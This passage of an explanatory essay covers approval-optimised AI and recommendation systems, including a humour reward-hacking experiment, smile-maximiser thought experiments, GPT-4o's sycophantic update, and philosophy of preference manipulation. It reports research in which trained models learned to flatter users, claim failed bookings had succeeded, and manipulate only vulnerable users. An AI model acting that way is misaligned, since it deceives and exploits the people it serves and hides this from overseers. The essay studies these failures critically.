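| Adding a laughing emoji | +0.31 | 310 |
| Earlier laughter from the partner | +0.10 | 6.6 |
| Larson's target for training | +0.015 | 1.3 |
| What training achieved | +0.0092 | 1.2 |

Reward hacking means scoring well on a training signal without doing what the signal was meant to reward. Larson planted the shortcuts as tests, which showed that the reward could be hacked. There is no evidence that the model discovered these shortcuts during training.

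Larson fixed the known weaknesses by deleting both speakers' laughter from the audience model's copy of the conversation. Adding "Haha!", "lol" and the like then made almost no difference. Three emoji and the emoticon "xD" were not on the deletion list, and each still raised the probability by 4.4 to 5.6 nats. The tuned model rarely used them, so they can't explain its results.

The bottom row of the table comes from the last of three rounds of training, the only one that used the corrected reward. In two further tests, the same model gained 0.0148 and 0.0086, also below the target. Its combined score, which included staying on topic and avoiding repetition, rose more clearly, from 0.65 to 0.74. But a model can raise that score without becoming wittier. In the first round, about two-thirds of the gain came from fewer conversations scoring zero, and a formatting fault could cause a zero.

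No people rated the replies, so the experiment can't show whether the final model was any funnier. Missing the target also doesn't show that a model can't learn conversational humour, because Larson tested only one family of models and one kind of reward.

Larson also tried a reward for surprise, which favoured replies that differed from an ordinary continuation of the conversation but resembled one with a twist. When Larson shuffled the words of real replies into nonsense, 13 of 50 passed the test, compared with 12 of 50 witty replies. A check for fluent language caught the nonsense, but combining it with the surprise test also rejected some of the witty replies. Larson abandoned the idea.

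### Machines that maximise smiles

The idea that a machine might produce signs of happiness without making people happy is older than these experiments. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then making that happiness the basic goal of more intelligent machines. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces if it became powerful enough.

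Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) called this contradictory, because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* answered that the machine might see the difference and still count both as smiles. Suppose its training photos show smiling people as positive examples, and frowns, cats and boats as negative ones. "Human smiles" fits these examples, but so does "anything shaped like a smile", because none of the photos shows a molecular smiley face.

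Yudkowsky added that even a perfect definition of a human smile would not be enough. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would appear to work. Once it was powerful, it could wire their faces into permanent smiles. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a machine told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into constant grins. Told to make them happy instead, it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

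In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) later admitted a different mistake. A machine rewarded for people's satisfaction could gain by modifying them to be easier to satisfy. He then considered the argument about smiley faces moot. His revised worry is a more extreme version of Russell's argument that recommendation systems could gain by making users more predictable.

These scenarios assume powers far beyond those of any existing system, but they suggest that the range of available actions matters as much as the reward. Weber and colleagues' robot could choose only from prepared jokes, faces and sounds, so it had few ways to earn a smile except by amusing someone. A language model can write anything, including "Haha!", although Larson's results show that training doesn't necessarily find every shortcut.

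### How far the comparison with engagement goes

Laughter in a comedy club is probably a better measure of enjoyment than engagement on a social media feed. The audience came to be amused, and a laugh usually follows a particular joke. A reply on X may be an angry objection, and an hour of scrolling may be mostly habit. But laughter and engagement can both increase without people enjoying themselves more. A comedian can get louder laughs from a fuller room, and a platform can get more viewing by autoplaying the next video.

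Both training experiments used a model's opinion or prediction instead of real laughter. Ranking scores also depend on predictions, but a platform can correct those with new data on what users do. GPT-4.1 and Larson's audience model were not corrected this way during training, so they could keep rewarding output they had misjudged. The experiments are therefore little help in estimating how often a recommendation system mispredicts its users' responses. They are more useful as examples of what happens when the predicted response is the wrong thing to maximise.

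A comedian hears within seconds whether a joke has worked, and a short-video app records a swipe just as fast. Neither can safely maximise the response at every moment. A long story may need a minute of silence before the punchline, and a comedian who cut every quiet line would lose the punchline too. Weber and colleagues allowed for this by ignoring reactions before the punchline. For a platform, the results that matter most, such as whether people stay subscribed, come much later.

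A comedian tells the whole room the same joke, so it has to work for people with different tastes. Jester and the learning robot chose jokes for one person at a time, as a feed does. Choosing this way can help someone who dislikes the crowd's favourites, but it also removes the pressure to find material that other people enjoy. A feed has no laughing crowd, but visible like counts can influence people in a similar way, as download counts did in the Music Lab experiment.

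People at a comedy show know that the performer is trying to make them laugh. Users of a feed may know that software chose the posts, but not which responses the posts were chosen to produce. People listening to a machine tell jokes can be just as uninformed. Weber and colleagues told the students that they would see two versions of the robot's program, but not that one version learned from their reactions.

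The comparison is weakest on how long the audience stays. A comedian with a ten-minute slot can get more laughter only by being funnier or by making people laugh more easily. A platform that maximises viewing time also gains when people stay longer than they wanted to. Weber and colleagues fixed the number of acts in advance, so their robot could not gain by keeping students in the room. A chatbot rewarded for the total number of laughs in a conversation with no set end would be rewarded for keeping people there, as a feed is.

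## How does optimising for approval change the content that gets made?

People who post videos, articles and jokes online keep making what gets a response and drop what doesn't. Because a ranking system determines how many people see each post, creators learn what the system promotes as well as what people like. When a company changes its ranking score, it can therefore change both what users see and what creators make.

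### What creators learn from a ranking

In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) describes engagement ranking as a "selection environment" for posts. Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply of posts available to everyone gradually changes.

This could happen even though the experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X found mixed effects on users' opinions. Those experiments changed the feeds of a tiny share of users, and creators kept posting for everyone else. Suppose ten years of ranking had made political posts twice as angry. Someone who switched to a chronological feed would still see these angrier posts, so comparing that person with someone who kept the algorithmic feed would miss much of the change.

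Clementson's article is a commentary, but there is some direct evidence that people learn this way. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, followed 7,331 Twitter users. People who got more likes and shares for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again. The likes came from other users, but ranking affects how many people see a post, and so how many can like it.

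### Clickbait and quality

Better content also gets more engagement, so ranking should give creators a reason to improve their work. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who divide their effort between quality and tricks, such as misleading headlines. Both increase engagement, but viewers like quality and dislike tricks. The paper looks for an equilibrium, in which no creator could do better by changing only their own strategy.

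They find, surprisingly, that the average quality of content can fall as tricks become harder to use. A simplified, invented example shows how. Suppose a video's engagement equals its quality plus its tricks, and viewers watch only if it has at least as much quality as trickery. A unit of quality costs the creator 2, and competition pushes every creator to spend 12 on each video.

| Cost of a unit of tricks | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Quality minus tricks |
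|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 1.75 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Creators need good material to get away with tricks, so they use the two together. When tricks take more effort, creators use less of both. They give up tricks only when tricks take more effort than quality, and viewers gain only then. A platform could therefore end up with worse videos if it makes clickbait slightly harder, but better ones if it makes clickbait much harder.

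The model also predicts that the best content will use the most tricks, and quality and the use of tricks were positively correlated in Twitter data. A familiar example is a carefully made video with a misleading thumbnail.

Models of this kind usually assume that viewers' preferences stay the same, as *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (2024) notes. They can show how creators respond to a fixed audience, but not what happens if viewers come to like what creators make.

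### Political parties and nursery rhymes

The clearest account of a ranking change altering what people post concerns Facebook, which began giving more weight to comments and reshares in 2018. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported on internal documents about the effects in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. One Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

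That is the party's own estimate, and parties have a motive to blame an algorithm for their attacks on opponents. But the people who wrote the posts were in a good position to know why they changed them.

Some producers test their work before the audience sees it. Moonbug Entertainment, which makes the animated nursery rhyme series *CoComelon*, brings young children into a London studio to watch its shows. A small screen near the main one, which the company calls the Distractatron, plays dull everyday scenes of about 20 seconds each, such as someone pouring coffee. Staff note when the child looks away from the show to the second screen. MDLinx's *This top 10 kid’s show actually hurts development* credits the New York Times with this account.

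The Distractatron measures whether a show holds a child's attention better than a dull alternative. A child who looks away has probably lost interest, but one who keeps watching may be enjoying a song or just reacting to movement. MDLinx cites research suggesting that rapid scene changes capture children's attention automatically.

The tests were meant to make the shows as attention-grabbing as possible, according to *‘CoComelon’ turns to UCLA to prove its videos aren’t addictive* (2026). But there appears to be no published comparison of episodes before and after testing, so it isn't clear how much the tests changed the series. There is also no good evidence of harm. Capsule quotes Rebecca Cowan, a professor at Walden University, who says no research on *CoComelon* supports the claim that its pace overstimulates children.

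Moonbug has since sought advice from a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles. Movieguide's *COCOMELON Studio Says It’s Content Isn’t Addicting…Yeah, Right* quotes a suggestion to "minimize distractions and tangential songs or storylines" in scenes about real life, which may make it harder for children to learn. A test that counts only how often children look away could favour keeping them in, since a sudden song may win back a child's attention while interrupting the lesson.

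Platforms are also making it easier for creators to learn what gets a response. In June 2026, Meta launched a tool that analyses Facebook creators' results and shows them what works and why (Stan, 2026, *Meta launches Creator Assistant AI for Facebook creators*). Creators once had to work this out from their view counts. If many of them get similar advice, their posts may become more alike, though the tool is too new for anyone to know.

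### Making content for one viewer

A recommendation system can choose only from what already exists. If nobody has made the video that a viewer would most like to watch, the system can only recommend something close to it. A generative model could make that video, even if nobody else would like it, and adjust the next one based on the viewer's response.

A system that searches through more possibilities finds things that people like more, but it also finds more things whose appeal it overestimates. Suppose people's enjoyment of different items has a standard deviation of 1, and the system's prediction errors are random and have the same standard deviation. The table shows the average result of choosing the item with the highest predicted enjoyment, in standard deviations above an average item.

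| Items to choose from | Predicted enjoyment | Actual enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Maya gains from the larger search, although the system overestimates her enjoyment by about twice as much. But if the errors are not random and the system consistently overrates some feature, a generative model can keep adding more of it, as Qwen3-8B did with absurdity when GPT-4.1 scored its jokes. Actual enjoyment could then fall while predicted enjoyment kept rising.

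The largest platforms already choose from billions of videos, but the system can now keep revising a video to suit one person, without waiting for a creator to notice what works.

### AI video feeds

Meta's Vibes and OpenAI's Sora app, the best-known feeds of AI-generated video, were less ambitious. People described the videos they wanted, a model generated them, and others could watch them in a feed. The software still chose from a catalogue, although it could grow much faster than one made of filmed videos.

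Meta added Vibes to its Meta AI app on 25 September 2025. According to Similarweb figures in *Meta AI app surges past 2.7 million daily users* (Çelebi, 2025), the app had 2.7 million daily users by 17 October, and daily installs had risen from under 200,000 to 300,000. Tom's Guide's *Meta AI’s mobile app just crossed 2 million daily users* cautions that Meta may also have been promoting the app on Facebook and Instagram. The app also includes a chatbot, so not everyone who opened it was there for the Vibes videos.

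Meta later released Vibes as a separate app. In mid-2026, AppGoblin's *Vibes* estimated that the Android version had 1.4 million installs but only 136,000 monthly users. These figures exclude iPhone users and anyone watching in the Meta AI app, but they don't suggest a mass audience.

OpenAI released the Sora app five days after Vibes. AP (2026) describes Sora as an attempt to win some of the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that short videos attract. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, studied TikTok while the company was building Sora. He said he got "addicted" and deleted TikTok after scrolling for three hours one Saturday (Constantin, 2026).

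Sora quickly topped Apple's app store, but its popularity was fading by the time OpenAI announced its closure in March 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*. OpenAI said it needed the computing power for other work. The app and website closed on 26 April, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI planned to revive the model and was in talks with a start-up that would turn it into a tool for professional film-makers. The feed itself therefore does not seem to be returning.

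None of these figures shows whether AI-generated videos make people watch longer, and neither company appears to have published an A/B test of that.

Meta has reported gains from choosing better among existing videos. *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said ranking improvements increased time spent on Instagram's short videos by over 4% in the third quarter of 2026. One improvement was to rank sequences of videos together instead of judging each video separately. Almost 45% of the short videos Instagram recommended were less than a day old, up more than 11 percentage points in one quarter. That increase gives creators a reason to post more often, though it doesn't show that they changed what they made.

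### How chatbots learn from approval

Chatbots already produce something new for each person, and companies train them partly on people's approval. Usually, the chatbot first learns to imitate good answers. People then compare pairs of its answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to score the preferred answers higher. Further training makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers.

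A common formula turns the scores into a prediction of which answer people will choose:

chance that people prefer answer A = 1/(1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit people's actual choices as closely as possible.

The reward model learns whatever helps it predict people's choices. If people prefer accurate answers but also like being agreed with, it will reward both. A chatbot trained on those rewards can become sycophantic, meaning it tends to flatter users or agree with them.

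*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five leading chatbots. In the comparisons that companies use for training, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. But the researchers also found some sycophancy before models were trained on such comparisons, so approval is not its only cause.

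### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made this problem obvious. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

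OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. An update that April added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

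The arithmetic is similar to that of a ranking score. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but 1.5 points lower on users' ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer scores 0.5 points higher overall (0.8 − 0.3). If each signal has half the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.25 points higher. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its weights.

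OpenAI's tests did not stop it from releasing a sycophantic model. The model did well on the company's standard evaluations, and users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. An A/B test that measures approval is a poor way to detect flattery, because flattery can increase approval.

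OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from users' ratings. OpenAI also said the ratings were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, wrote that "including thumbs up data at all is risky".

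OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help if people come to regret following flattering advice. But optimising for long-term satisfaction could also reward a chatbot for making people dependent on it, just as it could reward a recommendation system for changing people's tastes.

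### Learning whom to manipulate

Thumbs-up ratings could also teach a model to treat some people worse than others. Williams and Carroll (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training language models on feedback from simulated users. The models gave therapy-style support and advice, helped with bookings, and answered political questions.

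The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when this brought better feedback. In the booking task, for example, a model could earn approval by reporting that a failed booking had succeeded, because the user rated the conversation before discovering the problem.

In another test, only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation. The models learned to identify those users from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving well with everyone else.

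A hypothetical example shows why training can produce this result. Suppose an honest answer earns an average rating of 0.70 from everyone, while a manipulative answer earns 0.95 from vulnerable users and 0.20 from the rest.

| Strategy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.700 |
| Manipulative with everyone | 0.215 |
| Manipulative only with the vulnerable 2% | 0.705 |

Manipulating every user would sharply lower the model's ratings, but manipulating only vulnerable users raises them slightly. The company would barely notice the change in the average rating, and someone who read 20 random conversations would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Yet in conversations with vulnerable users, the manipulative answer scores 0.25 points higher, which gives the model a clear training signal.

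Williams and Carroll tried adding ordinary safety training and using another language model to filter out harmful answers during training. Both remedies helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes making the manipulation subtler. The trained models scored only slightly worse on standard tests of sycophancy, so a company relying on those tests could miss the problem.

The users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers designed some of them to respond well to manipulation. The results show that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but they don't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for manipulating them. The experiments also based the reward on user feedback, whereas OpenAI combined user feedback with other signals.

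### Sycophancy and real users

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained a chatbot on those ratings would therefore reward the behaviour that made people less willing to reconcile. However, the researchers measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, so the experiments don't show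 whether fewer of them later apologised.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations but were more common when people discussed subjects such as relationships. In some severe cases, Claude emphatically agreed with users who believed that others were persecuting them.

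Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. The study was observational, so the ratings might partly reflect the topics people were discussing. But the pattern appeared among real users, so the earlier experimental results are harder to dismiss as a product of simulation.

### What approval training improves

Training on human preferences has also made chatbots much more useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with versions trained on example answers written by people and on people's judgements of which answers were better. People preferred the answers of a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original, which had 175 billion.

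That result is partly circular, because the researchers trained the model to please people and then asked people whether they were pleased. But the trained models also did better on measures that didn't depend on people's preferences. For example, when they had to use only a supplied text, they made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. People evidently reward accuracy often enough for a model to learn it, at least when they can check the answer.

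Companies have also begun to measure flattery directly. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and could block a release over a model's behaviour even if A/B tests looked good. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In a preliminary sample of real conversations, GPT-5 was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying ones. OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself, but the results suggest that a company can greatly reduce flattery if it measures it.

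Many users were unhappy when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. Some complained that the new model was cold and that they had lost something like a friend, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. A chatbot can be warm without agreeing with everything a person says, so these users didn't necessarily want to be flattered. A thumbs-up doesn't reveal whether a person liked the warmth or the agreement.

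## Is it wrong to give people what they respond to?

When OpenAI restored GPT-4o, it gave paying customers a chatbot they had asked for, and many people would see nothing wrong with that. Showing funny videos to people who watch them doesn't seem wrong either. But a company could wrong its users by giving them what they respond to if it is bad for them, or if the company changed them so that they would respond to it. Philosophers were arguing about both possibilities long before recommendation systems existed.

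### The case for giving people what they choose

Nobody forces people to open TikTok or Netflix. An adult who spends an evening watching prank videos has decided how to use their free time, and a company needs a good reason to think it knows better.

Critics of popular entertainment also have a poor record. Eighteenth-century moralists warned that novels would corrupt young readers, but parents now worry that their children read too few. Jeremy Bentham founded utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. He held that the children's game push-pin is as valuable as poetry if it gives as much pleasure.

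The ancient philosopher Epicurus thought pleasure was the aim of life, and his opponents compared his followers to pigs. As John Stuart Mill recounts in *Utilitarianism*, the Epicureans replied that their accusers were the ones insulting human nature, because the accusers assumed that people can enjoy only what pigs enjoy. Someone who assumes that a feed built around enjoyment will be full of rubbish is similarly assuming that rubbish is all the audience can enjoy.

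If a platform stopped ranking by engagement and its employees decided what was good instead, they would be imposing their taste on millions of strangers. This would be paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. A platform could avoid this objection by ranking posts by what users say they want, because it would still be following their wishes. The evidence that people regret some of their viewing is a reason to ask them what they want.

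Defenders of recommendation systems can also point out that every editor shapes taste. A newspaper has to put something on its front page, and a feed has to start with some post. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses the same defence of nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. A cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level, so putting the healthy food there may seem harmless.

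The encyclopedia's answer is a story about a man on a crowded subway train who can't avoid bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival out of the door, making him late for a job interview. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse the push. Similarly, a platform can't avoid influencing its users, but it still has to justify how it chooses to influence them.

### Mill's higher pleasures

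Mill was a utilitarian too, but he thought that some pleasures are better in kind than others. For him, one pleasure is higher than another if almost everyone who has experienced both prefers it, even though it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other. He concluded that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and that if the fool disagrees, it is only because he knows just one side of the question.

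Viewing time is a poor guide to value by this standard. It counts every minute equally, whatever the pleasure, and it gives the choices of someone who has only ever watched pranks as much weight as those of someone who knows both pranks and documentaries.

Mill considered the objection that people who know the higher pleasures often choose the lower ones. He replied that some give in to temptation, and others have lost the ability to enjoy the higher ones. He called that ability "a very tender plant", which dies if people have no time or opportunity to use it. If he was right, a feed that stops offering documentaries to someone who has skipped a few could do them lasting harm.

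However, these replies make Mill's test hard to fail, because if a former lover of documentaries says she now prefers pranks, Mill can always answer that she is weak or no longer a competent judge. Hauskeller, in *No Philosophy for Swine*, also argues that Mill can't show that a human life is nobler than an animal's without tacitly relying on values other than pleasure. Someone who values documentaries more highly may still reasonably want a prank video after a long day at work. Mill opposed forcing people to do things for their own good, so his argument is a better reason to keep documentaries available than to remove prank videos.

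### The experience machine

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick questioned whether pleasure of any kind is all that makes a life go well. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great poem or being loved. In his 1989 version, people would plug in for life and forget they had. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of participants in one study and 71% in another did not want to plug in. If people cared only about how life feels from the inside, they should have wanted to.

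If Nozick was right, even a perfect measure of enjoyment would miss part of what is good for people. Someone might enjoy a false news story as much as a true one, or a chatbot's flattery as much as a friend's honest praise, and still be worse off. The argument applies less to a Korean drama, because viewers know it is fiction.

Later experiments weakened the evidence. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine they were already in such a machine, only 13% chose to leave it for reality. Dan Weijers asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half their life in one, and 55% chose the machine. One explanation is status quo bias, a tendency to prefer things as they are. The same bias could lead someone whose tastes a feed has changed to approve of her new tastes partly because she is used to them.

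### Wanting what is on offer

In a fable by La Fontaine, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to criticise the idea that a society should aim to satisfy people's wants. A utilitarian sees no loss if the fox never gets the grapes, because the fox doesn't want them. But the fox stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster called preferences like this adaptive.

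Elster also argued that if people's wants adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them, so their satisfaction couldn't help us choose between policies. A platform faces a milder version of this problem. If it recommends only short clips to someone until long films begin to bore her, she may report being very satisfied, but the company learns little from this about whether she would have been happier with films.

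Some adaptation is harmless or even admirable. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy because they have hidden causes, so people have not really decided on them for themselves. He contrasts these preferences with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their own tastes, for example by listening to opera until they like it.

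Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that a person's own appraisal picks out the worthwhile ones. A runner who injures a knee may come to love swimming and be glad of it. A viewer might likewise realise that her feed has gradually given her a taste for prank videos, and be happy to keep it. Her approval would count in favour of the taste on Bruckner's view, but on Colburn's view the way she acquired it would still be a problem.

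### Influence that bypasses judgement

Hidden causes also matter to philosophers who study manipulation, though they disagree about how to define it. Some say manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as well as people imagine. Most recommendations would not meet such a strict definition, since people usually see what the system offers and decide whether to watch.

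Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that people are not conscious of and could not easily notice. Some features of recommendation systems fit this definition better than others. A Netflix member, for example, may not realise that the software chose a film's artwork to suit them. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nagging and guilt trips are manipulative even though they are obvious to their targets. A platform can therefore be manipulative even if it discloses what it does.

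*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) suggests that manipulation means deliberately changing someone else's preferences without their permission. On this definition, a company whose system changed people's tastes by accident would not be manipulating them. The company would be harder to excuse if it discovered the effect and carried on because engagement had risen.

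Philosophers have had a similar dispute about advertising, which the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called "the manipulation of consumer desire" in 1958. Michael Phillips later gathered extensive evidence that critics vastly overestimate advertising's power. Platforms can likewise reply that critics overestimate their power over taste in entertainment, although hardly anyone has tested their long-term influence on it.

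### When the viewer changes

Suppose Maya loves documentaries, and a recommendation system turns her into a contented fan of prank videos. She approves of the change now, though she would have objected to it beforehand. If she had never seen a prank video and then discovered that she liked them, her earlier objection would have rested on ignorance. The case is harder if she already knew what prank videos were like and her tastes changed.

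In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues represent a person's preferences as a function that scores each action an AI system takes. The function can change, partly because of those actions, so a plan's total score depends on which version of the function is used.

Suppose Maya loves documentaries, and gives an evening of them 6 points and an evening of pranks 1. Three evenings of pranks would change her tastes, and from then on she would give pranks 9 points and documentaries 2. The system can show her ten evenings of documentaries or ten evenings of pranks.

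| Preferences that count | Ten evenings of documentaries | Ten evenings of pranks |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier: her tastes at the start | 60 | 10 |
| Current: her tastes on each evening | 60 | 66 |
| Later: her tastes at the end | 60 | 90 |

The 66 comes from three evenings at 1 point each and seven at 9. A system shows her documentaries if it counts her earlier preferences, and pranks if it counts her current or later ones. This comparison assumes that a point means the same to Maya before and after the change, which is debatable.

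If a system counts only Maya's earlier preferences, it has no incentive to change her into someone easier to please. But it would also ignore any later change of mind. If she had loved pranks at first, it would have kept showing them to her after she grew tired of them, and might have tried to make her like them again. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that encourages a user's unhealthy thought patterns because he endorsed them at the start.

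Counting earlier preferences can even lead a system to change someone. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimised for his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

Counting current preferences seems fair, because each evening is judged by the person living through it. Recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning on engagement implicitly work this way. The drawback is the incentive discussed earlier to turn people into users who give higher scores.

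There is reason to count people's later preferences, because people often judge things better in hindsight, but doing so ignores every objection they made along the way. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied with a result that would have horrified her at the start.

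One option is to judge recommendations by the tastes people would have developed without the system, which is one of the "safe shifts" discussed earlier. This avoids some of these problems, but it means giving up on helping anyone develop better tastes than they would have had anyway.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a more cautious rule. A system may follow a plan only if every version of the person that it could bring about would rate the plan at least as highly as inaction. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has suggested a similar test for nudges, under which people should judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it.

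Suppose that without the system, Maya would watch equal numbers of documentaries and prank videos. Showing her more pranks would be worse by her earlier tastes, and showing her more documentaries would be worse by her later ones, so the rule forbids changing the balance. The system could still find her better documentaries and funnier pranks. In other cases, though, the rule allows only inaction, and a company would have to decide what inaction means for a service that exists to recommend things.

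No formula based on the scores alone can determine which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues show this with two examples that have identical scores. In the one described earlier, a system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist who wants more conspiracy videos. In the other, an AI trainer nudges a tired woman called Diana off the couch to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge at first, but she is glad of it once she has more energy. Many people would condemn the first system and welcome the second. A formula that uses only the scores has to treat them alike, so someone has to judge whether each change is acceptable.

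### Preferences about preferences

One proposal is to leave that judgement to the user. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who wants a drug but wishes he did not. *Recommended Selves* (2026) applies this idea to people who use social media more than they would like. It argues that recommendation systems rely on behaviour that is a poor guide to which desires people want to have.

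Ashton and Franklin call a preference about another preference a meta-preference. They distinguish four combinations.

| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| Likes having that preference | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| Dislikes having that preference | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Maya could watch the same pranks for the same number of minutes whether she felt righteous or guilty about enjoying them. People can also have preferences about their future tastes. For example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. People can also care about how their tastes change, welcoming what they learn for themselves but objecting to manipulation.

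Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system able to predict how a recommendation would change someone should ask that person's permission first, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred. Someone who had watched a few 1970s musicals could then say whether this reflected their taste or was an anomaly.

This would help with Maya if she had a clear idea of the kind of viewer she wanted to be, and kept it while her tastes changed. Ashton and Franklin give some reason to expect she might. Walking past a fast-food restaurant can change what a person wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But they concede that a system could also try to change people's meta-preferences, and that nobody knows how easy this would be. For example, a run of videos mocking people who feel guilty about screen time might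 lead Maya to stop minding how much she watches.

The answers could also depend on how a company asks. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues note in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) that people often resolve conflicts between their preferences differently depending on their circumstances and how the issue is framed. A platform could therefore word its questions to get the permission it wanted. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Reflection doesn't always reveal what people truly want, since some feel most themselves when they act on emotion.

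Entertainment is an especially hard case because, while many smokers firmly wish they could quit, probably few people have a settled view on whether they would like to find pranks funnier. It is also hard for a platform to ask permission to change a taste that develops over hundreds of clips, because no single clip makes enough difference to ask about. A meta-preference is most useful when someone already holds it strongly, as when a person has decided to stop watching gambling videos. Maya may never have thought about whether she wants to like pranks, and if a platform asks her after a year of watching them, the feed may already have influenced her answer.

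## Can these systems be made to serve viewers better?

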